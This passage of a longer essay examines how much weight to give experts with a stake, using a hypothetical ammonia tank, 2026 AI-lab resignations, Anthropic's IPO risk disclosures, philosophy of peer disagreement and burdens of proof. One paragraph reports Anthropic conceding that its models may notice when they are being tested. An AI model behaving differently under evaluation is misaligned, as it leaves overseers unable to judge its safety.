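The rule tests sincerity, since it covers statements that a reasonable person would make only if she believed them. But someone can sincerely believe a false statement, even one that ruins her. In the simple model, the engineer's warning has a ratio of only 4 because she honestly mistakes a safe tank for a dangerous one 20% of the time.

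Congress also left out a clause, found in California's version of the exception, covering statements that expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace. For scientists, ridicule may be the greater harm. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said in a New York Times article carried by the Irish Times that AI researchers long kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist.

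### Whether the cost is real

It can be hard to measure how much an expert gave up by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign exit terms that barred him from criticising the company, as NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* recounts. He expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth, but OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry and he kept the shares. His refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected the loss when he refused. It would be much weaker evidence if he had known that OpenAI would back down.

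Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75 and already famous, so he probably lost less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. The greater loss may have been to his pride, since he said that part of him now regretted his life's work. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball regards the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself imposed. Hinton doesn't fit that account well, because he left the industry to warn people.

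An expert who loses one audience by speaking out may gain another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products", and within weeks he joined its rival Anthropic, where criticism of OpenAI does him no harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that year, turned down nearly $1 million in shares rather than sign a similar agreement, according to NDTV. He then published a long essay predicting rapid progress in AI and started an investment fund based on such predictions. Neither man necessarily planned any of this, but a listener who counts only what they gave up will overestimate their net loss.

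### One resignation among thousands

Even a costly and sincere warning may be weak evidence if the listener hears about it only because someone, somewhere, was bound to give one. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and that each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest over some period even if the risk is low. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^5000 = 99.3%

If the risk is high, a protest resignation is even closer to certain, so learning that one has occurred has a likelihood ratio of barely more than 1. The number of resignations is much more informative. If high risk tripled each employee's chance of resigning in protest to 0.3%, we would expect about 15 resignations instead of 5. Seeing 15 would then favour high risk by more than 600 to 1, seeing 5 would favour low risk by about 90 to 1, and seeing 9 would be almost no evidence either way.

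These ratios are so large because the calculation assumes that people resign independently and that we know both rates. But one person's resignation encourages others, and we don't know what rate to expect when the risk is low, which probably differs between companies. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that if a company deliberately hires people who worry about extinction, some of them will sometimes act on that worry. Anthropic should therefore see more protest resignations than an equally dangerous company that ignores such views when hiring.

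NDTV names seven people who left OpenAI or Anthropic in 2024 or early 2026 amid disputes or worries over safety. We can't learn much from that number without knowing how many of their colleagues had the same information and stayed, and how many of those stayed because they disagreed with those who left.

### The warnings of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left without any shares, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees' shares begin to vest after six. He told her that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

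The cost to Coxon seems real, and he clearly knew about it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, roughly double that of its previous funding round. But Mills doesn't say how much Coxon lost. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI. A warning about Anthropic alone might have raised the value of those shares, but he accused both companies and the race between them, so on balance owning the shares makes his statement slightly more costly to him.

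He could have waited two months, collected some shares and published the same post. He may have gone ahead because he thought the matter was urgent. He described his decision to the New York Times as a gradual emotional process in which something eventually "snapped", which suggests that he wasn't weighing what he stood to lose very closely. If so, we have good reason to think he was sincere, but less reason to assume that he waited for overwhelming evidence, as the engineer who spoke up only about strong signs did.

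The post also brought Coxon more than 110 million views and television interviews, which gave him an audience that rewarded him, whether or not he wanted one. His interests changed once he was known as a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. The first statement weakens his own case, so it deserves close to full weight. A reader who trusts Coxon because he spoke against his interest should trust that statement for the same reason.

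Coxon wrote mostly about what his colleagues believe, which is easier for him to know than the probability of extinction. Others have confirmed much of it. The Irish Times article describes messages in which one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Coxon also claimed that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. If that is true, their published estimates understate the risk they believe in, and a reader has reason to adjust them upwards to reflect those beliefs, though the beliefs themselves may be wrong.

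Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He said this under his own name while still employed at Anthropic, a few weeks before the share sale.

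Whether his 10% estimate went against his interest depends on which interest is meant. Any shares he holds give him a reason to estimate low, while his job as head of a safety team gives him a reason to estimate high. The forensic experiment suggested a starting guess of 0.64 units of log-odds for the effect of a stake. Correcting by that amount would raise his estimate to 17% if it is too low, or lower it to 5.5% if it is too high. Without knowing which stake is stronger, a reader should keep the 10% figure but give it less weight.

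Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder and others as calculated fear marketing. There is some evidence that it hurt Anthropic. George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, told the BBC that the recent comments had led him to tell some of his engineers to stop using the company's technology. But he also suggested that such talk might attract investors, in the same interview, which MyJoyOnline carried in *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*. The comments could have both effects, and one customer's account can't show which is larger.

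Hubinger's claims go against his interest to different degrees. His admission that there is no plan is the most awkward for him, because producing one is close to his job, although the admission also helps to justify more money for his team. State of AI reports that he called the risk from current models low. That remark suits his employer, which sells current models, so it should get less weight, as self-interested claims usually do.

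His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tend to be more worried. This might be because people grow more worried as they learn more, because Anthropic promotes people who share its founders' concerns, or because senior staff joined earlier, when most applicants were worried.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, since a company can't easily punish hundreds of people at once, and some employees joked that they had lost track of how many open letters they had signed. A slowdown across the industry would also leave each signer's employer in the same position relative to its rivals. With so many signers, the letter is good evidence that worry is common among people who build AI, but it is weaker evidence of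 how worried each of them is. Someone could reasonably sign whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%.

The video testimonies gathered by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, cover fewer people in more detail. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters article, describes several. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said that the leading companies were racing each other more or less blindfolded. The speakers also said that their employers celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution, which supports the idea that employees who warn about risk are at a disadvantage inside the companies. However, Palisade had good reason to look for worried people, who in turn had good reason to take part, so nobody can infer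 from the videos what share of employees agrees with the speakers.

But the BBC also found several sceptics who had worked at OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of its report. Some answered questions about the warnings with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

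Anyone with shares in an AI company has a reason to offer reassurances, so the reassurances deserve less weight, though the same may not be true of the warnings. The objection about missing detail doesn't deserve less weight, because it is an argument that readers can check against what Coxon wrote. Laughter may not express disagreement. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety company, said people in the industry joked partly because they had been hearing the idea for years.

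Silence is even harder to interpret. When speaking up is risky, many worried people will say nothing, like the engineer who kept quiet about weak signs because she feared for her job. Several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind spoke publicly within days of Coxon's post. They had presumably held the same opinions the week before, so a reader who had taken their silence for calm would have been wrong. Speaking was also less risky for them than for Coxon because he had gone first, and their statements deserve less weight than their number suggests because his post prompted them.

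### Warnings that the law compels

In early October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, in which it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI developed or operated without enough safeguards. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This looks like a clear statement against interest, because the company is warning the people it wants to invest.

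US law requires any company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of the investment. Investors can sue if the company leaves out an important risk and the shares then fall, but usually nothing happens if it lists a risk that never materialises. A company's financial stake normally gives it a reason to play down risks, but here it gives the company's lawyers a reason to list almost any risk. Suppose they would include a warning about extinction 95% of the time if the risk were serious and 80% of the time if it were negligible. The likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2, so the warning would raise a reader's probability that the risk is serious from 10% to about 12%.

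A defender of the warning could reply that lawyers rarely include one like it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested in such a document that their product could lead to human extinction. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, spent about 38 pages on risks when it listed in June. But Anthropic had less choice than most companies about including the warning. Its own head of alignment science had just publicly put the risk above 10%, and omitting it would have given any future plaintiff strong evidence against the company.

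The warning is also milder than Hubinger's. It gives no probability, and much of the section describes disasters by their effect on the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage saying that a serious accident at any AI company might bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". According to the same article, the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that the prospectus also suggests Anthropic is the company best placed to handle the danger. That claim should get less weight because it helps sell the shares.

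Anthropic's warning doesn't seem to have deterred investors. But Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought misbehaving models should make them doubt whether the company can keep growing.

Readers will learn more from admissions too specific to appear in a generic list of risks. Anthropic concedes that its models may notice when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge how safe they are. It also says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure it adequately against a catastrophe, which outsiders can ask insurers about.

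Legal liability makes reassurance in a prospectus more credible than reassurance elsewhere. A chief executive who tells a conference that his models are under control risks little by being wrong, but if he signs a prospectus that says so, investors may sue him. The usual advice to discount a company's reassurances and take its warnings seriously applies less strongly to a prospectus.

### Why people who believe the warnings keep building

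A common reply to these warnings is that nobody who really believed them would keep building AI. If actions reveal beliefs, employees who stay must think the risk is small, whatever they write.

An ordinary employee's decision to stay is weak evidence that she doubts the danger. A researcher might believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. If she resigns, she loses her pay, and her own chance of dying barely changes because thousands of other people will carry on. Even a purely selfish person could therefore believe in the danger and stay. If 98% of employees who believe the warnings stay, compared with 99.9% of those who disbelieve them, then learning that an employee has stayed gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for believing the warnings, so it should barely change our estimate of whether she believes them.

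An unselfish researcher can also have reasons to stay. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic, saying people there understand the risks but think no rival will be as careful. Executives have further reasons to continue, since Chinese companies might overtake them and an agreement among American companies to slow down might break antitrust law.

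Continuing to build AI is stronger evidence that someone doubts their own high risk estimate if that person could change the pace alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the AI nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". But executives could believe the risk is real and still continue. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), suggests that they may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. She adds that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions. Someone who would get most of the gains from a gamble and bear little of the loss may accept odds that everyone else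 would reject.

Some employees say they would give up their shares to make the world safer. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* asks whether they will still do so once the share sale has made them rich. The question is fair, because promising a sacrifice is easier than making one. Coxon actually lost shares, which is better evidence of sincerity than a promise to give them up.

The researcher's estimate of the danger may go against her interest, but her belief that she helps by staying does not. Suppose she thinks her work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, which is an excellent reason to stay. If her work instead raises the chance by the same amount, because it helps her company move faster, it would cause 80,000 deaths on average. She can't measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction,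 and her salary and shares depend on her believing that it is good, so a listener should discount that belief as they would the engineer's claim of safety.

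## Disagreement between interested and disinterested experts

The engineer puts the chance of a serious leak at 1 in 1,000 and the academic puts it at 1 in 50. Philosophers have written a great deal about how to respond to such disagreements, mostly between epistemic peers, meaning people who are equally good judges of the question. If peers should give each other's views equal weight, the weight the engineer's estimate deserves depends largely on whether her stake is a reason to treat her as less than the academic's peer.

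### Two definitions of a peer

Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and have had the same exposure to the evidence and arguments. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers only how likely each person is to be wrong. He says you count someone as a peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, likewise treats peers as equally likely to be right.

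The engineer and the academic can't be peers under Kelly's definition, because only the engineer has read the maintenance logs. They could be peers under Elga's if her stake reduces her accuracy as much as the logs improve it. Elga's definition is more useful to the resident because it measures both access and bias by their effect on accuracy.

Elga holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of close horse races. You think you and your friend are equally good at judging who won, but whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you were right. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the results. Elga finds this conclusion absurd, so he rejects the 70% confidence that leads to it.

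His full view also covers people who aren't peers. When you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, suppose you expect your friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements, because she can't think straight in the heat. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

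A stake can play the same role as the heat. Before anyone looks at this particular tank, the resident can ask how often a company engineer is wrong when she disagrees with an outside academic and her answer protects her job. If he thinks it is half the time, the engineer and the academic are peers despite the stake. Elga deliberately offers no method for finding this figure because he thinks it depends too much on the subject.

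### Reasons that don't depend on the dispute

The main principle in Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* is one he calls Independence. When you judge how far to trust someone's belief about a claim, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own belief. This rules out arguing that the tank is dangerous, so the engineer is wrong, so her opinion can be ignored. That kind of argument would let you dismiss any number of experts.

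Bias is a permissible reason for discounting an opinion because you can often detect it without settling the question. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, quotes Christensen's example of a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can give his opinion less weight without reassessing either performance. Likewise, the resident can find out who pays the engineer without knowing anything about welds.

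But some accusations of bias fail Christensen's test. A resident who says that no honest engineer could call this tank safe, so the company must have influenced her, has inferred the bias from the disputed answer. Devotion to a cause is a harder case. Suppose the academic has campaigned against ammonia tanks for thirty years. Calling this fanaticism assumes that the tanks are fairly safe, since thirty years of campaigning might be a sensible response if they aren't. The resident can still say that a change of mind would now embarrass the academic, which is true whether or not the tanks are dangerous.

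A reader's own opinion can also affect how biased he thinks an expert is. Suppose two residents both think there is a 50% chance that the engineer's stake makes her say "safe" regardless of the evidence, and that she is otherwise right 80% of the time. One starts out 90% sure that the tank is dangerous and the other 10% sure. When she says "safe", the worried resident should become 79% sure that her stake produced the answer, and the other resident 57% sure. The arithmetic is correct, and harmless if the worried resident's 90% comes from separate evidence, such as a record of past leaks. But if it comes from the reasoning she disputes, he is using his side of the argument to discredit hers. Someone who did this with every engineer he disagreed with would, like the horse-race judge, become sure that engineers were corrupt without having checked a tank.

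### How much the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, even though the evidence still supports 0.2. The problem is worse if both misread the evidence. Two peers who arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 from evidence that supports 0.3 would settle on 0.8, which seems to count as reasonable on the equal weight view.

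Kelly therefore holds that a person should count both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. A mathematician who has a sound proof should lose some confidence if many colleagues independently call it unsound, but the proof still counts as evidence. Other people's opinions are evidence only if they are reliable, just as red litmus paper is evidence of acid only because litmus reliably turns red in acid. On this account, a stake makes an expert's belief weaker evidence. If an engineer's stake determines her answer half the time, her answer is less informative, just as a red strip would be if half the strips in the packet were red to begin with.

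Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Conciliating doesn't excuse the person who misread the rest of the evidence. He agrees with Kelly that a third party who can read the evidence for herself should end up below 0.5, because the evidence supports 0.2 and the two peers' opinions offset each other.

The resident is a third party too, but he can't read the logs. Kelly accepts that when someone has only other people's opinions to go on, those opinions determine what it is reasonable to believe. He and Elga would therefore give the resident much the same advice about anything he must take on trust. They differ about claims the resident can check. If the engineer publishes a calculation he can follow, Kelly would have him give it full weight, even if she is less than a peer.

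The academic's dissent gives the resident reason to think the engineer may have made a mistake, but it is also evidence about the tank itself. The academic's estimate of 1 in 50 would be evidence about the tank even if the engineer had never given one. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Chen and Worsnip argue that philosophers have concentrated on disagreement as a sign of faulty reasoning and neglected its role as ordinary evidence about the question.

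### Seeing bias mainly in opponents

All these accounts let a reader discount a biased expert, so they depend heavily on how well people recognise bias. Ballantyne thinks people do this badly. He examines several arguments that an opponent is biased. One is "I am right, and she is as clever and well informed as I am, so she must be biased", which could be used against anybody. Another is that the evidence is so strong that only a biased person could resist it. This applies to the Flat Earth Society, but few serious disputes involve evidence that strong.

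People also reason that one side must be biased and that they themselves are not. Ballantyne cites psychological research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. People judge others by their actions but judge themselves by introspection, which can't reveal most biases. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that an informed person who disagrees must have a motive. In one experiment, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a stronger influence on him than supporters did. Vanity also contributes. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work above average.

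Ballantyne compares a person who has learned of this research to a pilot flying high enough to run short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing, so she can't trust her fuel calculation just because it still seems right. She needs an oxygen meter. Similarly, once the engineer knows that jobs can bias estimates, she needs a better check than her own sense that she has thought about it and is being objective. Trying to correct one's own bias is unreliable too. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but people who try hard to think of opposing arguments sometimes become more convinced that they were right.

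The remaining way to argue that an opponent is biased is to identify a factor that tends to bias people and show that it applies to the opponent, while knowing of nothing that offsets it. Discounting an expert's estimate because of a stake relies on this kind of argument. Ballantyne warns that people's theories of bias can be too cynical and that they rarely look for offsetting factors. For example, Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge whose training helps him resist favouritism. Ballantyne still accepts some easy cases, including the father without such training and climate researchers paid by the oil industry. He concludes that in harder disputes we can't dismiss our opponents as biased as often as we would like, and should become less confident in our own views.

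A job at the company that owns the tank seems closer to the easy cases. The measurements from drug research and the forensic experiment also give some support to the theory that pay biases experts, which is more evidence than people usually have when they accuse each other of bias. They don't rule out an offsetting factor, so the resident should still allow for the licence that the engineer could lose. He should also consider his own stake, because if he owns a house two streets from the tank, its price may rise when the tank is removed. One precaution is to write down how much he would discount each expert's view, for either possible answer, before he learns which answer each gave.

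### When both sides have a stake

Suppose the engineer and the academic are each right 80% of the time when no stake interferes, but half the time the engineer's stake makes her say "safe" regardless of the evidence. She says "safe" and the academic says "dangerous". A resident who started at 50% should now be 73% sure that the tank is dangerous, because the academic's answer is 4 times as likely if the tank is dangerous than if it is safe, while the engineer's is only 1.5 times as likely if it is safe than if it is dangerous.

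The resident then learns that a developer who wants the site is paying the academic, and judges this stake to be as strong as the engineer's. The academic's ratio also falls to 1.5, and the resident goes back to 50%. Nothing he has learned supports the engineer, so he has no reason to go below 50%. People arguing about bias often make the mistake of treating a motive on one side as evidence for the other, even though the other side also has a motive.

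With numerical estimates, the added doubt widens the range. If the resident has no view of his own and averages 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 in log-odds, he gets about 0.45%. If each estimate has an ordinary error of one unit of log-odds, the range one standard deviation either side of that average is 0.2% to 0.9%. Suppose he also thinks that each expert's stake shifts the estimate by the same average amount in opposite directions, give or take two units. The corrections cancel and the average stays at 0.45%, but the range widens to about 0.1% to 2.1%, so he should be much less confident in his best guess.

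It matters that the resident judged the two stakes equal. Almost everyone who studies a subject gains something from being believed, and a company under suspicion can exploit this by pointing out that its critics have careers too. The scientists who found passive smoking harmful presumably wanted grants and promotion, but that doesn't make them as unreliable as the reviewers funded by tobacco companies.

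### Motivated reasoning and lost justification

A stake may make an expert's belief unjustified even when the belief is true. In *Skepticism Motivated*, Carter and McKenna distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and believing it because those reasons are good. They imagine Rae, who irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work but accepts the same three in a Frenchman's. Her evidence is good, but Carter and McKenna think her belief is unjustified because she accepted the evidence for an irrelevant reason. Much the same is true of an engineer who accepts a scan because it shows that a tank is safe, but would have rejected an equally good scan that didn't.

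In a US survey, 78% of people on the political left and 19% on the right thought that most scientists agree that the world is warming. When asked about nuclear waste, 20% on the left and 37% on the right thought that most scientists agree that there are safe ways to bury it. The US National Academy of Sciences has reported a consensus in favour of both claims, so each side was worse at recognising the consensus it disliked.

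One objection is that such people are just deferring to authorities, which is usually sensible. Carter and McKenna answer that it is sensible to defer to someone because she is likely to be right, but not because she shares your values, and the research suggests that people often defer for the second reason. Another objection is that a belief is justified if the person holds it on good evidence. Carter and McKenna answer that she must also use the evidence competently, which Rae doesn't do.

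They contrast their view with that of the philosopher Katia Vavova, who holds that people who discover an irrelevant influence on a belief should revise it to the extent that they have good independent reason to think it mistaken. Her principle suits the resident better, since he wants to know whether the tank is safe, not whether the engineer deserves credit for believing so. The idea of lost justification is also too blunt for most real experts. Someone who checks bad news a little harder than good news isn't quite like Rae, and a likelihood ratio can express the difference.

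Carter and McKenna mention some evidence that politically motivated reasoning doesn't affect experts when they judge matters within their own field. But the forensic psychologists were also working within their field, and a short meeting with a lawyer shifted their scores. Perhaps training protects experts from political bias better than from the wish to please a client.

### When better access outweighs bias

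Elga separates two things we rely on in an adviser, her information and her judgement. A weather forecaster who is drunk may have all the satellite data and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sober forecaster may lack a crucial fact, for instance that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she says there is a 5% chance of rain, you shouldn't adopt her 5%. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding:

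P(rain, given that her probabilities are P′) = P′(rain, given what you know and she doesn't)

The engineer has seen the company's logs but may be biased by working there, while the academic is disinterested but hasn't seen them. The resident would most like to know what the academic would say after reading the logs. If the company shares them, the resident can find out, and no longer has to weigh the engineer's access against the engineer's possible bias.

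If it refuses, he has to compare the two experts as they are. With b as before, let a be how often the engineer is right when her stake doesn't interfere, and c how often the disinterested academic is right. When she says "safe" and the academic says "dangerous", hers is the stronger evidence if

b < (a − c) ÷ (a + c − 1)

With the earlier figures of 95% for her and 75% for the academic, the limit is 0.29. If the resident started at 50%, she and the academic are peers in Elga's sense for this kind of disagreement at exactly that limit.

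For values of b from the drug research, the table shows how accurate the engineer would have to be for her reassurance to outweigh the academic's warning.

| Chance b that the stake fixes the report | Academic right 75% of the time | Academic right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (randomised trials) | 82% | 63% |
| 0.27 (sponsored drug studies overall) | 93% | 67% |
| 0.35 (cost-effectiveness studies) | Impossible | 71% |
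| 0.91 (observational studies) | Impossible | Impossible |

Inside knowledge can make up for a stake when outsiders know almost nothing, or when the method leaves the insider few choices. But if the stake makes engineers report that a risk is low whatever the evidence more than about a third of the time, even a perfectly informed engineer's reassurance should move the resident less than a warning from an academic who is right 75% of the time. These values come from medicine, and engineers may be better or worse.

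If the engineer instead says "dangerous" and the academic says "safe", the engineer's answer goes against her interest. Unless she has a hidden stake, it keeps its full likelihood ratio of 19, compared with 3 for the academic's answer. A resident who started at 50% should then be 86% sure of the danger, even though the academic is independent.

### Colleagues who make the same mistakes

The company might reply to the academic by producing nine more engineers who agree with the first. Elga accepts that many peers should outweigh a single opinion, even your own. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you get a different answer, you should believe them. But this assumes they worked independently, and colleagues often don't.

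Suppose each expert's error has variance v and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n estimates then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, whereas for independent experts it would be v ÷ n. So n correlated experts are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten colleagues at ρ = 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

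| Correlation ρ | Ten experts count as | A thousand experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If equally accurate experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, any number of those experts counts as at most 1 ÷ ρ independent experts. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is two, so three academics with independent errors, each as accurate as one of the engineers, would outweigh any number of engineers.

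A shared stake is one source of correlation. If every engineer has an ordinary error of variance σ² and they all share one bias whose size is uncertain by τ², then

ρ = τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

If the bias is as uncertain as each engineer's own judgement, ρ is 0.5. The formula for counting experts covers only the uncertainty that remains after the resident has corrected for the average bias.

People with different employers can also make the same mistakes. Critics of AI companies may read one another's work, write for the same journals and share a dislike of the industry. Safety researchers may have entered the field after reading the same few books, and may depend on the same donors and use one another's estimates as starting points. Carter and McKenna cite research in which people in a group who heard more arguments for a view they already held moved to a more extreme version of it. Elga's account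 suggests another cause. He thinks that in disputes involving many connected questions, such as abortion, people will mostly regard someone as a peer only if that person already agrees with them on related matters. He defends this, but a community that chooses its advisers this way will hear them repeat its own errors and take that as confirmation.

Any value of ρ for these groups is a guess, but ρ is unlikely to be zero, so a reader shouldn't count each signature on either side as a separate judgement. Agreement between people whose stakes differ is more informative. Suppose the town's residents' group, which wants the tank gone, has its own expert, whose stake determines the answer half the time. If that expert and the company's engineer both call the tank dangerous, and each is otherwise right 80% of the time, their ratios of 1.5 and 4 multiply to 6 and raise a resident's probability that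 the tank is dangerous from 10% to 40%. Two experts from the residents' group would raise it only to 20% if their stakes acted independently, and to 15% if one instruction determined both answers.

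## Whether the party that gains should carry the burden of proof

After hearing the engineer, the academic and anyone else who will talk to him, the resident may still not know whether the tank is safe, and the town has to decide anyway. A burden of proof is the rule that says which side loses if the evidence settles nothing. Many people would put it on the company because the company profits from the tank. They could mean any of three things:

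1. The company must show that the tank is safe before it may use it.
2. People need more evidence to believe the company's claims than to believe the same claims from someone else.
3. The company must examine conclusions it welcomes harder than conclusions it dislikes.

These are burdens on action, on belief and on inquiry. An argument for one of them is often a poor argument for the others.

### Clifford's shipowner

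In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knew was old, badly built and often in need of repair. His doubts made him unhappy, but an overhaul would have cost him a lot. So he told himself that the ship had survived many storms and that Providence would surely protect the families on board. By the time it sailed, he sincerely believed it was sound. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

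Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The story best supports the burden on inquiry. The owner wrongly stifled his doubts instead of investigating them, which is a plain case of motivated reasoning. Clifford also considers the reply that only the action was wrong, since an owner can be certain that his ship is sound and still owe his passengers an inspection. He accepts that the owner owes them one, but thinks this duty isn't enough, because someone who already believes a thing, or even wishes to, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. If the owner had inspected the hull himself, he would probably have judged it sound, so it seems better to have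 someone else inspect it.

Clifford gives little support to the idea that the claims of people who profit need extra evidence. His rule that it is wrong for anyone, anywhere, to believe anything on insufficient evidence sets the same standard for everybody. In his second story, some people on an island accuse the teachers of an unpopular religion of stealing children from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the accusers could easily have got for themselves. Clifford mentions no financial motive for the accusers, but he condemns them as he condemns the shipowner, and would do so even if the charges had later turned out to be true. A residents' group that campaigns against the tank therefore has the same duty to inquire as the company.

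Clifford is also hard on people like the resident. When a busy man protests that he has no time to study a difficult question, Clifford answers that he should then have no time to believe. But he adds that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief. On his view, the resident can vote on the tank without first believing that it is safe or dangerous.

### Law, debate and the search for truth

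In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that the criminal courts, often cited by people who want an unequal burden of proof, are a misleading model. They think unequal burdens suit activities whose main aim is something other than truth. In a formal debate, a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the judges are comparing performances. A criminal court presumes that the accused is innocent in order to protect her rights, without taking a position on whether she is. In one New Zealand case, the police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been illegal. A court concerned mainly with truth could have used the evidence and dealt with the police separately.

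Dare and Kingsbury argue that an unequal burden of proof usually hinders science. Doctors long believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report that a bacterium was involved, and by 1988 they had run a trial showing that antibiotics worked. The US National Institutes of Health didn't accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think that doctors had treated the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could shift. A new theory has to meet the same standard as the old one. Its supporters often have more work to do, but only because the old theory's supporters have already done theirs.

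In the doctors' defence, the old treatment healed about 95% of patients with few side effects, while the first antibiotics had unpleasant ones. Dare and Kingsbury accept that this may have justified caution, but it would have been caution about what to prescribe. A doctor could have thought that bacteria probably caused ulcers and still prescribed the safer drug until she knew more.

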